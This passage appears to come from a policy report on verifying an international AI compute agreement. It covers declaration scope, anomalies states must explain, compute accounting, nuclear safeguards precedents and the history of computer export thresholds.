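A compute agreement could fairly easily copy the way banks add up deposits. Each provider would total a customer's use across its own data centres over a fixed period, probably months instead of a day, because training takes longer than making a deposit. No provider could calculate the invented customer's full total, however, because none sees all 30 chips. American banks also see only the deposits made with them, and a ban on deliberate splitting covers what their separate totals miss. That ban works because prosecutors can obtain records from every bank and compel witnesses to testify. An inspectorate would not have these powers over companies in three countries.

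### Purpose or arithmetic?

A rule based on purpose can cover schemes that the drafters did not foresee, and it exempts a firm whose ten offices each need their own computers. But purpose is hard to prove in a dispute between states. A firm that splits up its chips can cite rents, power supply or the wish to keep computers near its staff, and some of these reasons may be true even if it also wanted to avoid a declaration. Whose purpose matters is also unclear. The MIRI clause forbids "Parties", meaning states, to disaggregate chips to evade the rules. If a company did this without its government's knowledge, treaty partners would have to argue about whether the government should have known.

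A numerical rule avoids these arguments because the firm has 120 chips whatever its reasons. But it also covers owners who never intended to combine their hardware, and it encourages others to stay just below the rule's total. These drawbacks seem acceptable when the rule requires only a short form. If a declaration leads to inspections or compulsory relocation, as in the MIRI draft, the same rule would be much harsher on a firm with ordinary offices.

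A treaty could also presume that all sites with the same owner count together unless the owner shows that they work separately. The firm would then declare its 120 chips or let inspectors see how its offices are connected, and nobody would have to establish what its managers intended. The November 2026 US rule uses a similar presumption. According to Katten, if a data centre refuses to provide information about its customers, the rule presumes that its supplier knows of a prohibited use.

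It seems best for states to hold each other to numbers and presumptions, and to ban deliberate splitting in their own criminal law, because a national prosecutor can read a company's emails and an international inspector usually can't. The treaty could require each state to pass such a law, but this would not help if the government itself ordered the splitting. Its treaty partners would then have to rely on chip counts from factories and records from providers abroad.

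## Which anomalies can a state be required to explain?

Factory counts and billing records from abroad are useful only if a government has to respond when they disagree with its declaration. An anomaly is an observation that does not fit what a state has declared. Suppose a register lists 10,000 AI chips in a building and an inspector counts 12,000. If the agreement requires the state to list every chip, the state has to explain the other 2,000. If the agreement requires only the building's address, the count does not contradict anything the state had to declare, and the state can decline to discuss it.

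The scope of the declaration determines which questions a state must answer. The state must answer questions about whether its declaration is complete as well as whether it is correct. Nuclear inspectors check both, according to a 1995 IAEA document quoted in Arms Control Law's *On the scope of IAEA safeguards in Iran* (2013). But a declaration is complete if it includes everything the agreement asks for, so a state has no duty to explain anything outside that scope unless the agreement adds a separate right to ask about it.

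### Four observations under four scopes

The table shows whether each of four observations would contradict a declaration under four hypothetical agreements. Each agreement requires a state to declare one list: every AI chip and its location; clusters above 1,000 H100-equivalents; data centres above 10 megawatts, with their power ratings; or training runs above 10²⁵ FLOP.

| Observation | Chips | Clusters | Sites | Runs only |
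|---|---|---|---|---|
| A known site draws more power than its chips need | Only if the extra power runs unlisted AI chips | Only if it runs AI chips missing from the cluster's entry | Only if the draw exceeds the declared rating | No |
| Sales records show chips that are in no register | Yes | Only if they form a large cluster | Only if they are in an undeclared large data centre | No |
| A large undeclared building uses a lot of power | Only if it holds AI chips | Only if it holds a large cluster | Yes, if it is a data centre | Only if a large run took place there |
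| Many small sites are each below the threshold | Only if some chips are unlisted | No, unless the sites count as one cluster | No, unless they count as one site | Only if they jointly carried out a large run |

Suppose a site with 10,000 declared H100s, which need about 10 megawatts, draws 14. The extra 4 megawatts could power 4,000 undeclared H100s, but it could also power ordinary servers or a wasteful cooling system. If the state had to declare only its chips, inspectors would have no declared power figure and would have to argue from an estimate. If it had to declare only its sites and their power ratings, it could rate this one at 20 megawatts and add the 4,000 chips without exceeding that. If it had to declare both the chips and the site's usual power draw, the two figures would conflict, and it would have to explain why.

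Missing chips are easiest to pursue when chips themselves are declarable. If manufacturers shipped 50,000 chips to a country whose register lists 42,000, the government would have to show that the other 8,000 broke, went abroad or are in storage. Under the cluster rule, it could reply that the 8,000 are in groups of 1,000 or fewer, and nobody would be entitled to see them. About 4.5 million frontier AI chips have no traced owner, including 1.12 million attributed to China, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. They expect that further work could reduce the untraced total to around a million. Most of these chips are probably in ordinary use, but a register of every chip would initially raise questions about many of them.

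The large building is the opposite case, because outsiders can see it but don't know what it contains. A facility with 10,000 H100s fits in about 2,000 square metres and needs an array of cooling towers. Koopmanschap and Barten call this combination anomalous, since only 3 percent of US commercial buildings below 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower at all. But such a building could also be a cryptocurrency mine. The US government has identified 137 mining sites with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts, an average of 75 megawatts each. Their steady demand for electricity resembles a data centre's. If a rule covered only AI clusters, a state might satisfy it by answering that the building is a cryptocurrency mine. If the rule covered every large computing facility, whatever its purpose, the state would already have had to declare the mine.

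Small sites are hard to detect under any of the rules. Koopmanschap and Barten note that 100 H100-equivalents fit in a 12-metre shipping container and have no distinctive cooling equipment. If a hundred such containers together completed a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, their government would have broken the rule on runs, but inspectors might have seen nothing to ask about. A rule on clusters would cover the containers only if it included one of the anti-splitting clauses discussed earlier. Scher and Thiergart (2024) warn in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that sites of about 5,000 chips could jointly carry out a large training run. This is one reason they would rather track chips through the supply chain than search for secret data centres.

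A declaration that covers only runs works worst in these cases, because power bills, sales records and buildings are evidence about hardware, and the state would have made no claim about its hardware. However, Baker and colleagues point out that if an agreement only caps the computing power each state may own, inspectors need declarations of ownership and a search for hidden clusters but no information about how that computing power is used.

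### A separate right to ask

Under the MIRI draft's article on disputes, any member may raise a concern about another's compliance even without a mismatch, including about "ambiguous situations". The other government must acknowledge the concern within 36 hours and clarify it within five days. Scher and colleagues adapted this procedure from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows ten days for clarification, and they suggest that even five may be too long for AI.

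A government could use this article to ask about a large building without first proving that it contains AI chips. But the draft does not define what counts as an adequate clarification, so a state asked why a warehouse uses so much electricity can give a short answer and claim to have complied. This is less of a problem when an inspector counts 2,000 extra chips, because both sides know roughly what evidence would settle the matter, such as serial numbers and delivery records.

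A dissatisfied government can ask the Executive Council, which initially consists of the United States and China, for a challenge inspection. The host must grant access within 24 hours of the council's decision, and in the meantime officials from another member may search people and vehicles leaving the site. However, the council decides by consensus, so either country could block an inspection on its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention has the opposite default: a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its council vote to stop it. An AI agreement with a narrow scope would need that default more, because more of the questions raised under it would concern things that nobody had to declare.

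For declared clusters, the MIRI draft has a stronger remedy. If the treaty's technical body cannot get enough assurance about how the chips are used, the owner must switch them off, and inspectors must keep checking that they stay off. Nobody has to prove a violation first. This remedy works only for hardware that inspectors can reach, so a state that intends to cheat has another reason not to declare a cluster.

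Baker and colleagues suggest a more gradual response to ambiguous evidence. Inspectors would first ask for clarification, preferably through a permanent commission of experts. If that failed, they could check more of the suspicious site's work or interview more of its staff. They could then ask for more intrusive access and, in an extreme case, demand that the state turn off some or all of its AI clusters during the investigation. Baker and colleagues also propose partial penalties, so that a state cannot commit a large violation through many small ones that each remain in doubt.

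### Accounting for computing time

At a declared data centre, the most useful anomaly may be computing time that the declared work does not account for. Baker and colleagues call the search for such time compute accounting. They would count computing rather than electricity because electricity has many other uses.

The calculation is a subtraction:

unexplained remainder = number of chips × speed × utilisation × time − declared operations.

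Inspectors can count the chips and, with a meter on each server, measure how many hours they were active. Utilisation is much harder to establish. It ranges from below 1 percent to around 90 percent depending on the hardware and the work, according to Baker and colleagues, and inspectors cannot easily deduce it from power use. One reason is that a chip often recalculates an intermediate result during training because fetching the stored result from memory would be slower. The chip performs both calculations, but only one counts towards the size of the training run.

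The paper outlines three ways to do the accounting. Inspectors can assume that the declared work ran as efficiently as practically possible, and check whether it would have filled the active hours. They can instead estimate the operations from power, temperature and other measurements, and limit how much recalculation the operator may claim. Or they can compare each chip's power use over time with the pattern that the declared work should produce, though nobody yet knows how easily someone could fake that pattern.

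A small uncertainty becomes very large at a big site. Suppose inspectors know the average utilisation of 100,000 H100s over 90 days to within five percentage points. This figure is an assumption for illustration, not one that Baker and colleagues give. The uncertainty amounts to

100,000 × 989 × 10¹² × 7,776,000 × 0.05 ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP,

or 38 training runs of 10²⁴ FLOP, the size at which the MIRI draft's ban begins. To notice a single run of that size, inspectors would have to know the utilisation to within about 0.13 percentage points. Even the weather matters at that level. Baker and colleagues cite a report by Meta that the speed of one of its large training runs varied by 1 to 2 percent with the time of day. If the site averages 40 percent utilisation, a change of 1 percent in its output over 90 days is about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, three banned runs.

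More frequent accounts would reduce only some errors. The same five points come to about 4 × 10²³ FLOP on a single day, which is below the ban's threshold. If the daily errors were random and independent, many would cancel out, leaving a total error of around 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP over the 90 days. But if inspectors have misjudged how efficiently the operator's software runs, they will make the same mistake every day, and the full 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP will remain.

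An honest company can also fail the test. Suppose it achieves 40 percent utilisation at this site and declares all its work, but inspectors believe that 50 percent is achievable. They would calculate that the declared work needed only four-fifths of the time, leaving enough for 77 runs of 10²⁴ FLOP. But if they assume 40 percent and the company secretly achieves 50, it can hide 77 runs of that size. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors base their estimates on operators' actual utilisation and help inefficient operators improve.

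A company that wants to hide a run can also exaggerate its declared work, for example by claiming to have done the same job twice or by adding useless calculations to its code. Baker and colleagues propose checking for duplicates and scanning code for padding, which they consider harder to detect.

These errors make a low run threshold impossible to enforce by subtraction alone. At a site of 100,000 chips, they would be large enough to hide dozens of banned runs every quarter, even if the operator had done nothing wrong. Inspectors could demand an explanation each time, but the operator would have no better figures to offer. With the same five-point uncertainty, a 90-day account can rule out a hidden run of 10²⁴ FLOP only at sites below about 2,600 H100s. The limit is about 26,000 H100s for 10²⁵ FLOP and about 260,000 for 10²⁶.

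A ban at 10²⁴ FLOP therefore needs evidence of what the chips were doing. The MIRI draft provides for this through continuous monitoring, repeat runs of declared work, and limits on the links between chips. Scher and Thiergart describe the aim as showing that too few unverified chip-hours remain for a violation, which they acknowledge is difficult with most methods of identifying a chip's work. A disclosure agreement could be less strict. It might require an explanation only when more than 10 percent of a site's theoretical capacity was unaccounted for, and set that figure separately from the threshold for declaring runs. At the 100,000-chip site, 10 percent is 7.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the account would be a useful check on a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP but a poor one on a threshold of 10²⁵.

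### Material unaccounted for

Nuclear inspectors have the same problem in plants that handle plutonium as a liquid or powder. Operators add what came in to what was there at the start, subtract what went out, and compare the result with what they measure in the plant. The difference is called "material unaccounted for". It is almost never zero, because every measurement has some error and some plutonium sticks inside pipes.

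Japan's Rokkasho plant is designed to separate roughly 8 tonnes of plutonium a year from used reactor fuel. If its operator and inspectors could measure that amount to within 1 percent, the uncertainty would be 80 kilograms, ten times the 8 kilograms that the IAEA treats as potentially enough for a bomb. Inspectors therefore ask whether a difference between recorded and measured plutonium is larger than known measurement errors would produce, rather than treating every difference as a sign of theft. They rely on other evidence for smaller losses. Scher and colleagues quote IAEA figures of more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and 23,000 seals at nuclear facilities.

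If a nuclear plant's material accounts show a discrepancy, the operator can stop the plant, flush the pipes and measure what comes out, which may resolve the discrepancy months later. Compute accounts cannot be checked this way because unused computing time leaves nothing to measure. If nobody recorded what the chips were doing in March, a thorough inspection in June cannot establish it, so the agreement would have to require operators to keep records before any question arose.

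### Iraq in 1991 and North Korea in 1992

A broad duty to declare does not help if inspectors look only at what a state has chosen to show them. Iraq had a safeguards agreement that covered all its peaceful nuclear material. Thome (1992), a former member of the IAEA team that later investigated Iraq's weapons programme, wrote that before 1991 the agency knew only what it had learned from inspecting the Tuwaitha research centre twice a year. Iraq was running a parallel programme to enrich uranium at undeclared sites, but inspectors had no observation that contradicted its declarations.

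After the Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to declare all its nuclear activities. Inspectors spent most of their first visit, in May 1991, checking Iraq's new declaration at and around Tuwaitha. They also made a short-notice visit to Tarmiya, which proved to be an enrichment site. According to an IAEA report from that year, they went because a UN commission had designated the site. The commission could choose places that Iraq had not listed. This power was a version of the separate right to ask, imposed on a government that had just lost a war.

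Inspectors also found that Iraq had made and separated plutonium in facilities already under safeguards. Iraq replied that the amount was insignificant and the work experimental. The record of a 1991 IAEA meeting shows that the agency's head rejected this excuse because Iraq's agreement required it to report the work regardless. Under a compute agreement with a threshold, however, a state accused of an undeclared training run could avoid a violation by showing that the run was below the limit.

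Inspectors can ask a state to explain an observation that falls within the scope of what it must declare, as they did in North Korea. In its first declaration, in 1992, North Korea reported separating about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation. Inspectors took samples at the plant, and radioactive decay in the material indicated that North Korea had separated plutonium on several occasions. It had to explain the difference because all its plutonium was declarable. The IAEA asked to inspect two places that it suspected of holding undeclared waste, and North Korea refused. In 2003 the agency's head said that North Korea had never allowed it to verify the 1992 declaration, according to a statement published by the Acronym Institute. Because of the mismatch, the agency could question North Korea and report it for not answering, but could not make it answer.

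A state can be required to explain what inspectors find at undeclared locations, provided that the agreement covers it. The head of the IAEA said that, after about two years, Iran had still not resolved questions about nuclear material at such locations. The duty to explain can also continue after a declared site is damaged or destroyed. After armed attacks on Iran's nuclear facilities, the agency reminded Iran in November 2025 that it had to report on the damaged sites and their material "without delay" (IAEA, 2026). A compute agreement should likewise require a state to account for the chips in a data centre that burns down or is bombed.

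### When two honest declarations disagree

Some anomalies result from the reporting rules themselves. For example, one country's declared chemical exports may not match another's declared imports because governments can apply different minimum concentrations, so only one of the two may count a given shipment.

Suppose a company exports 200 tonnes of a mixture containing 25 percent triethanolamine. The exporting country has chosen to count mixtures above 10 percent, so it reports 50 tonnes of the chemical. The importing country uses the internationally agreed limit of 30 percent and reports nothing. Officials may have to trace the shipment to learn that nobody broke a rule. A cargo that leaves in December and arrives in January can also create a mismatch, because the two countries report it in different years.

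Compute declarations could produce the same confusion. If the exporting country counts gaming cards above a certain speed and the importing country counts only chips designed for data centres, their totals will disagree every year. A shared list of models would prevent most of these disputes, and serial numbers would help officials resolve the rest. Without such rules, inspectors might become so used to mismatches that they overlook one caused by smuggling.

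### How broad should the duty be?

A broader scope lets inspectors ask about more things, but it also produces more false alarms. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, few enough for an inspectorate to look into individually. A site with 100 H100-equivalents needs only about 100 kilowatts, and millions of ordinary businesses use that much. If inspectors screened two million of these businesses with a test that wrongly flagged 1 percent, they would have 20,000 false alarms to ask about, while there may be no more than 30,000 data centres of that size or larger in the world.

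Explanations also take a long time to prepare. In November 1995 the IAEA asked Iraq for a complete account of its former nuclear programme. Iraq sent a draft in March 1996, and an IAEA report describes a mission from May to July to clear up its ambiguities and contradictions. Iraq submitted the final text in September but kept adding clarifications until August 1997, according to a document circulated by the IAEA. In December 1998 questions remained about weapons design and foreign help, partly because documents were missing, though the agency saw no key disarmament issue outstanding, according to a statement published by the Acronym Institute. A country's whole weapons programme is much harder to document than one data centre, but the MIRI draft's five days would be short even for a company that had to reconstruct three months of work by 100,000 chips.

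Answers can also reveal secrets. An operator might be able to explain a remainder only by showing when it trained a new model or how efficient its software is. Under the MIRI draft, the technical body must pass everything it receives, unfiltered, to the United States and China, so each government would see answers from the other country's companies. Baker and colleagues would keep most of this information inside secure computers that report only whether the declared work passes a test. That works better for routine checks than for an unexpected anomaly, which a person may need to examine in detail.

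Governments could also misuse a right to ask about anomalies. A state might ask about dozens of buildings with high electricity use to learn which ones belong to its rival's armed forces. The MIRI draft limits challenge inspections to 20 a year in each country but sets no limit on questions.

A reasonable compromise is to require short declarations of all packaged AI chips and all large computing sites, since most of the evidence outsiders can get concerns these. The agreement would state how large a gap in a site's computing time must be before the operator has to explain it. For anything else, a government could ask a limited number of questions each year, and would have to describe what it had observed and which rule it suspected the other state of breaking. Questions about items that should have been declared would not count towards the limit.

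## What happened to earlier limits on computer performance?

Since the early 1990s, the United States and its partners have required export licences for computers above a set speed. No other threshold for computing power has such a long record. They have had to raise the limit repeatedly because ordinary computers kept reaching it.

The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states that includes the United States and Russia but not China, sets the international version of the limit. Its members agree by consensus on lists of weapons and dual-use goods to control. The lists date from 1996 and members revise them every year, most recently on 5 December 2025, according to the University of Liège's *Chaudfontaine Newsletter* (2025). Each member applies them through its own export licensing. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance*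 (2006) explains that members also exchange some information about their exports to non-members. But no member has to report how many computers it owns or what they are used for, so the arrangement is not a declaration regime.

### Two ways to rate a computer

In 1991 the US Commerce Department began to rate computers by composite theoretical performance (CTP), measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). The calculation had three steps:

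1. Work out how many operations each processing unit can perform per second.
2. Multiply that rate by 1/3 + (word length ÷ 96), where word length is the number of bits in each number. A 64-bit operation counts in full, a 32-bit one as two-thirds and a 16-bit one as half.
3. Add the units together at a discount. If they have separate memories and fast links, the first counts in full, the next 31 at 75 percent, the next 32 at 60 percent, and later ones at 45 or 30 percent.

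A machine with 64 identical units therefore scored 1 + 31 × 0.75 + 32 × 0.60 = 43.45 times as much as one unit.

The second step caused trouble when makers of ordinary chips added fast arithmetic on short numbers for video and sound. A chip that could do four 16-bit operations in the time of one 64-bit operation doubled its score, though it was no better at scientific work. The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that this overstated some systems' scientific capability by up to a factor of two. (Total processing performance, the measure now used for AI chips, would give both rates the same score.) CTP also ignored the time a processor spends waiting for data from memory, according to *Export Controls* (2000), a report by the General Accounting Office, Congress's audit agency.

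The bureau's main complaint was that CTP treated two kinds of computer alike. Vector supercomputers, which apply one instruction to a whole row of numbers at once, were expensive, specially ordered machines with important military uses. Computers built from many cheap processors could reach the same score, but anyone could buy the parts.

In December 2005 Wassenaar members replaced CTP with adjusted peak performance (APP), measured in weighted teraflops (WT):

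APP = W₁R₁ + W₂R₂ + … + WₙRₙ.

R is how many trillions of floating-point additions and multiplications a processor can perform each second on numbers of 64 bits or more. W is 0.9 for a vector processor and 0.3 for any other. The bureau called the lower weight a "rough approximation" of how the two kinds compared across a range of applications. If 100 processors each perform 10 billion operations per second, they score 0.9 WT as vector processors and 0.3 WT as ordinary ones. Under the first limit of 0.75 WT, only the vector machine needed a licence.

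APP is easier to calculate, but it reflects what governments wanted from computers in 2005. A processor that cannot do 64-bit arithmetic scores zero, so an AI chip built only for shorter numbers would score zero, as would a data centre with 100,000 of them. The United States needed different measures when it began to restrict AI chips in 2022.

### Three decades of thresholds

From January 1996 the United States sorted countries into four tiers for computer exports. It required no licences for exports to tier 1, mainly Western Europe and Japan, and essentially banned exports of fast computers to tier 4, so only tiers 2 and 3 had performance limits. Tier 3 had 50 countries, including China, Russia, India and Israel, according to an earlier GAO report. Where the tier 3 limits differed from the general ones, the table shows the tier 3 limits.

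| Date | Limit | Where it applied |
|---|---|---|
| Until 1998 | 260 MTOPS | Start of US national security controls, with exceptions for many exports |
| Until January 1996 | 1,500 MTOPS | Most US exports needed no licence up to this level |
| January 1996 | 2,000 MTOPS | The same, and military buyers in tier 3 |
| January 1996 | 7,000 MTOPS | Civilian buyers in tier 3 |
| Before August 2000 | 20,000 MTOPS | Civilian buyers in tier 3 |
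| August 2000 | 28,000 MTOPS | All buyers in tier 3 |
| Until December 2005 | 190,000 MTOPS | Wassenaar list (in US rules until April 2006) |
| December 2005 | 0.75 WT | Wassenaar list (US rules from April 2006) |
| December 2011 | 3 WT | Wassenaar list (US rules from July 2012) |
| Until December 2021 | 29 WT | Wassenaar list (in US rules until March 2023) |
| December 2021 | 70 WT | Wassenaar list (US rules from March 2023) |

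The Federal Register's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2011 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2012) records the 2011 increase, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of 2021 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions* (2023) records the 2021 one. The table omits some increases, such as those members made in December 2009 and in December 2015. The Federal Register's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2016) records the 2015 increase.

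There is no fixed rate for converting MTOPS to WT. In 2006, the Bureau of Industry and Security converted some of its lesser limits by finding a chip with the old score, calculating its APP and rounding up. One limit of 12,000 MTOPS became 0.003 WT, while another of 28,000 MTOPS became 0.002 WT, so the higher limit became the lower one. Growth in the limits is therefore best calculated separately for each unit. Below, it is compared with the growth in speed of the world's fastest computer on Linpack, the standard speed test for supercomputers. The record holders were Japan's Numerical Wind Tunnel in late 1995 (170 billion operations per second), the American BlueGene/L in late 2005 (281 trillion) and Japan's Fugaku in late 2021 (442,000 trillion).

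| Period | Limit | Growth of limit | Growth of fastest computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1996 to December 2005 | 7,000 to 190,000 MTOPS | 27-fold, 39% a year | 1,650-fold, 110% a year |
| December 2005 to December 2021 | 0.75 to 70 WT | 93-fold, 33% a year | 1,575-fold, 58% a year |

The limits rose much more slowly than the records because governments raised them to keep up with mass-market servers, while record-breaking machines also gained speed by adding more processors. In August 2000 the White House expected eight-processor computers rated at 26,000 MTOPS to be widely available early the next year, so it set the tier 3 limit at 28,000, only 8 percent above that rating. In 2021 members were concerned that large servers used for banking, health care and fraud detection were approaching the limit of 29 WT. They expected a new limit of 70 WT to leave room for "a few years' growth",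 according to the Bureau of Industry and Security.

Officials forgot about some limits. One US rule required the government to notify Congress before licensing computers for military or police users in states it considered sponsors of terrorism, but exempted computers below 500 MTOPS. After the control level rose to 2,000 MTOPS in 1998, every controlled computer was too fast to qualify for the exemption, but officials repeatedly overlooked it and removed it only in 2006.

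### Could anyone control the machines?

Seymour Goodman studied computer exports for the US government. His 1998 paper with Wolcott and Homer, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, sets out three conditions for such a limit to succeed. Some important security problems must require fast computers, some country of concern must have the skills and means to work on those problems, and the computers must have features that make control possible.

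The study found plenty of evidence for the first condition. It listed 172 military applications that ran on computers of up to 28,000 MTOPS, though some might also have run on slower machines. The second condition was harder to assess, because US security agencies gave few answers when Goodman and his co-authors asked them which countries could use fast computers for which applications.

Advances in technology kept undermining the third condition. A 1995 Stanford study that Goodman co-wrote concluded that nobody could control computers of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS, and that machines of 7,000 MTOPS would be available worldwide by 1997. The government then chose 7,000 MTOPS as its limit for civilian buyers in tier 3. By August 2000 the fastest mass-market chip alone scored between 3,000 and 4,000 MTOPS, above the 1996 limit for military buyers. A chip rated at 6,100 MTOPS was due that autumn. Manufacturers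 expected to make tens of thousands of such processors a month, too many for officials to track.

Buyers could also upgrade a computer after delivery. GAO gives the example of a computer with four processor slots but only one processor. The exporter would probably not need a licence, and the buyer could later add three more uncontrolled processors. One proposed remedy was to rate each computer as if all its processor slots were full. Critics replied that the owner could still install faster chips when the next generation came out, or link several computers together.

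Linking computers together weakened the limits most. By May 1999 engineers had built clusters of up to about 70,000 MTOPS from readily available parts, two and a half times the limit that the White House chose in August 2000. Lawrence Livermore, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, estimated that linking the computers added only 10 to 30 percent to their cost. The clusters performed up to about a third as well as the best purpose-built parallel machines. Officials at Los Alamos, another weapons laboratory, told GAO that running a cluster was harder than building one, but that people in China and India had the skills to build them. Buyers still needed traditional supercomputers for problems that could not be divided among many processors, and industry experts put that market at around 300 machines a year.

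GAO concluded that the controls were ineffective because they applied to individual machines. It listed 12 ideas for improving or supplementing them, from counting processors to linking the limit to a public ranking of the 500 fastest computers. Most of the ideas did not address clusters, and nobody had fully assessed whether any of them would work. GAO recommended that a panel of experts assess them, but the Commerce and Defense departments said they were already reviewing the matter. They provided no documents on this work when GAO asked for them.

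The same auditors thought the government sometimes raised the limit too quickly. GAO's *Export Controls* (2001) found that the president had not adequately justified another increase in January 2001. The government based a later increase on a forecast that computers with 32 Itanium processors would soon be common. When GAO surveyed ten manufacturers, only Unisys had one, according to IT World Canada. GAO criticized officials for relying too heavily on evidence from the computer industry, which wanted to sell more freely, so advances in technology were not the only reason the limits rose.

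### The clause on added processors

The Wassenaar list has a provision against one form of splitting. It controls "electronic assemblies", such as processor boards, that are specially designed or modified so that several of them together can exceed the limit. A single board may therefore need a licence even if it scores far below the limit by itself.

Suppose a board scores 10 WT and fits a computer that can hold eight of them. The full machine would score 80 WT, above the 70 WT limit, so the exporter needs a licence for each board sold separately. If the largest computer in the product range holds only six boards, the total cannot exceed 60 WT and the boards are exempt. The test depends on the hardware's design, not the buyer's plans, so officials can apply it using the product's specifications. Some US licence exceptions also had a knowledge test. Under the 2006 rules, an exporter could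 not use the exception for computers if it knew the buyer would use the goods to raise a machine above the permitted level.

The clause does not cover ordinary clusters. Under the technical notes for APP, exporters do not add up processors connected by a local area network, or by any link "implemented by 'software'". A thousand servers on an office-type network therefore count as a thousand separate computers, even if they work on one problem. In 2006 the list also covered equipment for linking computers at more than 1.25 gigabytes per second. But officials and manufacturers had told GAO that controls on network hardware would be extremely difficult or impossible to establish, because the hardware was cheap and factories around the world made it.

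The exclusion makes sense for an exporter, who can't know how a customer will connect a server. The owner does know, so a declaration can count what someone has assembled, as the MIRI draft does with its tests of location, links and joint use.

### What a duty to declare could do differently

An export limit is meant to stop someone from getting a machine, so it fails once that person can buy or build an equivalent elsewhere. A duty to declare aims only to have the machine reported. If such a duty had existed in 2000, a laboratory that built a 70,000 MTOPS cluster from ordinary, easily bought parts would still have had to report it.

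US export rules offer a limited test of this idea. In 1997 exporters sent several fast computers without licences to Russian nuclear weapons laboratories and to a military user in China. Congress then required companies to give notice before exporting such computers to countries of concern, and they reported 938 proposed exports, according to GAO's *1998 Legislative Mandate for High Performance Computers*. Three departments besides Commerce could object within ten days, and the exporter then needed a licence. This worked as a reporting duty for machines that were too common to license individually. But in August 2000 the government decided to raise the notice threshold from 12,500 to 28,000 MTOPS, the same as the new licensing limit. After this took effect in February 2001, every computer that required a notice also required a licence. The government gave up the information from notices when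 it relaxed the licensing rule, although it could have kept the lower threshold for notices.

Few computer exports still needed a licence by the time the unit of measurement changed. The Bureau of Industry and Security expected the switch to Adjusted Peak Performance (APP) to reduce licence applications for these computers by six over six months, or about 90 percent, which implies about seven applications in the same period under the old limit. An office could easily check so few applications, but they provided little information about how much computing power other countries had.

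A declaration threshold that never moves has the opposite problem, because it eventually covers ordinary computers. If states had fixed one at 7,000 MTOPS in 1996, a workstation with two of the 6,100 MTOPS chips expected in late 2000 would have exceeded it, and a duty meant for laboratories would have extended to design offices and small firms. The 2006 limit of 0.75 WT would also have become too low. Nvidia rates an H100 at 67 trillion 64-bit operations per second, so even at the lower weight a single chip scores 20 WT, about 27 times that limit. A duty to declare is workable only while an inspectorate can handle the number of owners above the threshold, so the threshold has to rise as ordinary hardware improves, though it can stay well below any limit on exports or use.

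Wide availability also makes declarations harder to check. Inspectors in 2000 could not have relied on sales records to find an undeclared cluster, because its owner might have bought a few hundred ordinary PCs from local shops. AI chips are easier to trace for now, since a handful of companies make nearly all the advanced ones. If developers could train dangerous models on hardware as common as those PCs, a state could leave a cluster out of its declaration, and its treaty partners would have no manufacturer's count to check the declaration against.

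## How quickly do AI compute thresholds go out of date?

Governments kept raising their old limits on computer exports because ordinary machines kept reaching them. Cheaper chips would create similar pressure to raise a threshold for AI compute. Better training methods create pressure to lower it, because developers can then train an equally capable model with fewer operations. A growing share of a model's ability also comes from computing that a training threshold may not count, and raising or lowering the threshold does not correct for that.

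### Cheaper chips

Since 2023 the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49 percent more performance each year, after inflation, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026. At that rate, the performance a dollar buys doubles every 1.7 years. Epoch AI's earlier *Trends in GPU price-performance* found a doubling time of 2.07 years for machine-learning GPUs, or growth of about 40 percent a year.

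Epoch AI calculated the newer figure by dividing the combined performance of the chips sold in each quarter from 2023 to 2025 by what buyers paid for them, then fitting an exponential trend to the twelve results. The 90 percent confidence interval is 36 to 66 percent a year. Epoch AI measured performance as total processing performance, which the MIRI draft also uses for its cluster threshold, so the rate applies directly to that threshold.

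Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100-equivalents cost about $500,000 in 2025. If that cost falls in line with the 49 percent trend, it will be about $68,000 in 2030, and a fixed threshold will cover small firms and university groups that could not previously afford that much compute. Some buyers already pay much less than the trend implies. The H100 itself has become only slightly cheaper ($30,000 in 2023 and $26,000 in 2025), but newer chips do far more per dollar. At the average price for late 2025, 16 H100-equivalents cost about $180,000 before servers and network equipment.

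Performance per dollar improves in jumps. It rose by only 6 percent a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as Nvidia's Blackwell generation took over the market. Officials who reviewed a threshold in mid-2024 would have seen little reason to change it, but 18 months later they would have found it badly out of date. An agreement that adjusts its cluster threshold for price should therefore use measured prices instead of an assumed yearly rate of improvement.

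### Better training methods

Researchers usually express algorithmic efficiency as the yearly fall in the training compute needed to reach a given capability. If the requirement falls by a factor of r each year, a run at a fixed threshold will match one that once needed ten times as much compute after

log 10 ÷ log r years.

Published values of r range from barely above 1 to 300, even excluding the most obvious outliers. The usual figure of 3 comes from Ho and colleagues (2024), who studied models from 2012 to 2023 and looked only at pre-training.

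*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts its central estimate at 6. It places models on a common scale of capability and treats each model's score as

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b,

where k is the gain from more compute and b reflects the quality of the algorithms and data. Among frontier models that were not distilled from others, b rose by 0.297 a year. With k at 0.168, the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by exp(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6, each year. Repeating the calculation for three families of models gave anything from 1, which means no progress at all, to 50.

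The highest figures come from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which sorts models from 2023 to 2025 by their scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a combination of several tests. For each score, the paper fits a line through the models that reached it with less training compute than any before them. The median line shows the compute needed falling 16-fold each year. An average of the lines, weighted by the author's judgement, gives about 60-fold.

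| Yearly fall in compute needed | Time until a fixed threshold allows ten times as much | Origin of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 2.1 years | Ho and colleagues |
| 6-fold | 1.3 years | *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* |
| 16-fold | 0.8 years | MIRI, median |
| 60-fold | 0.6 years | MIRI, weighted average |

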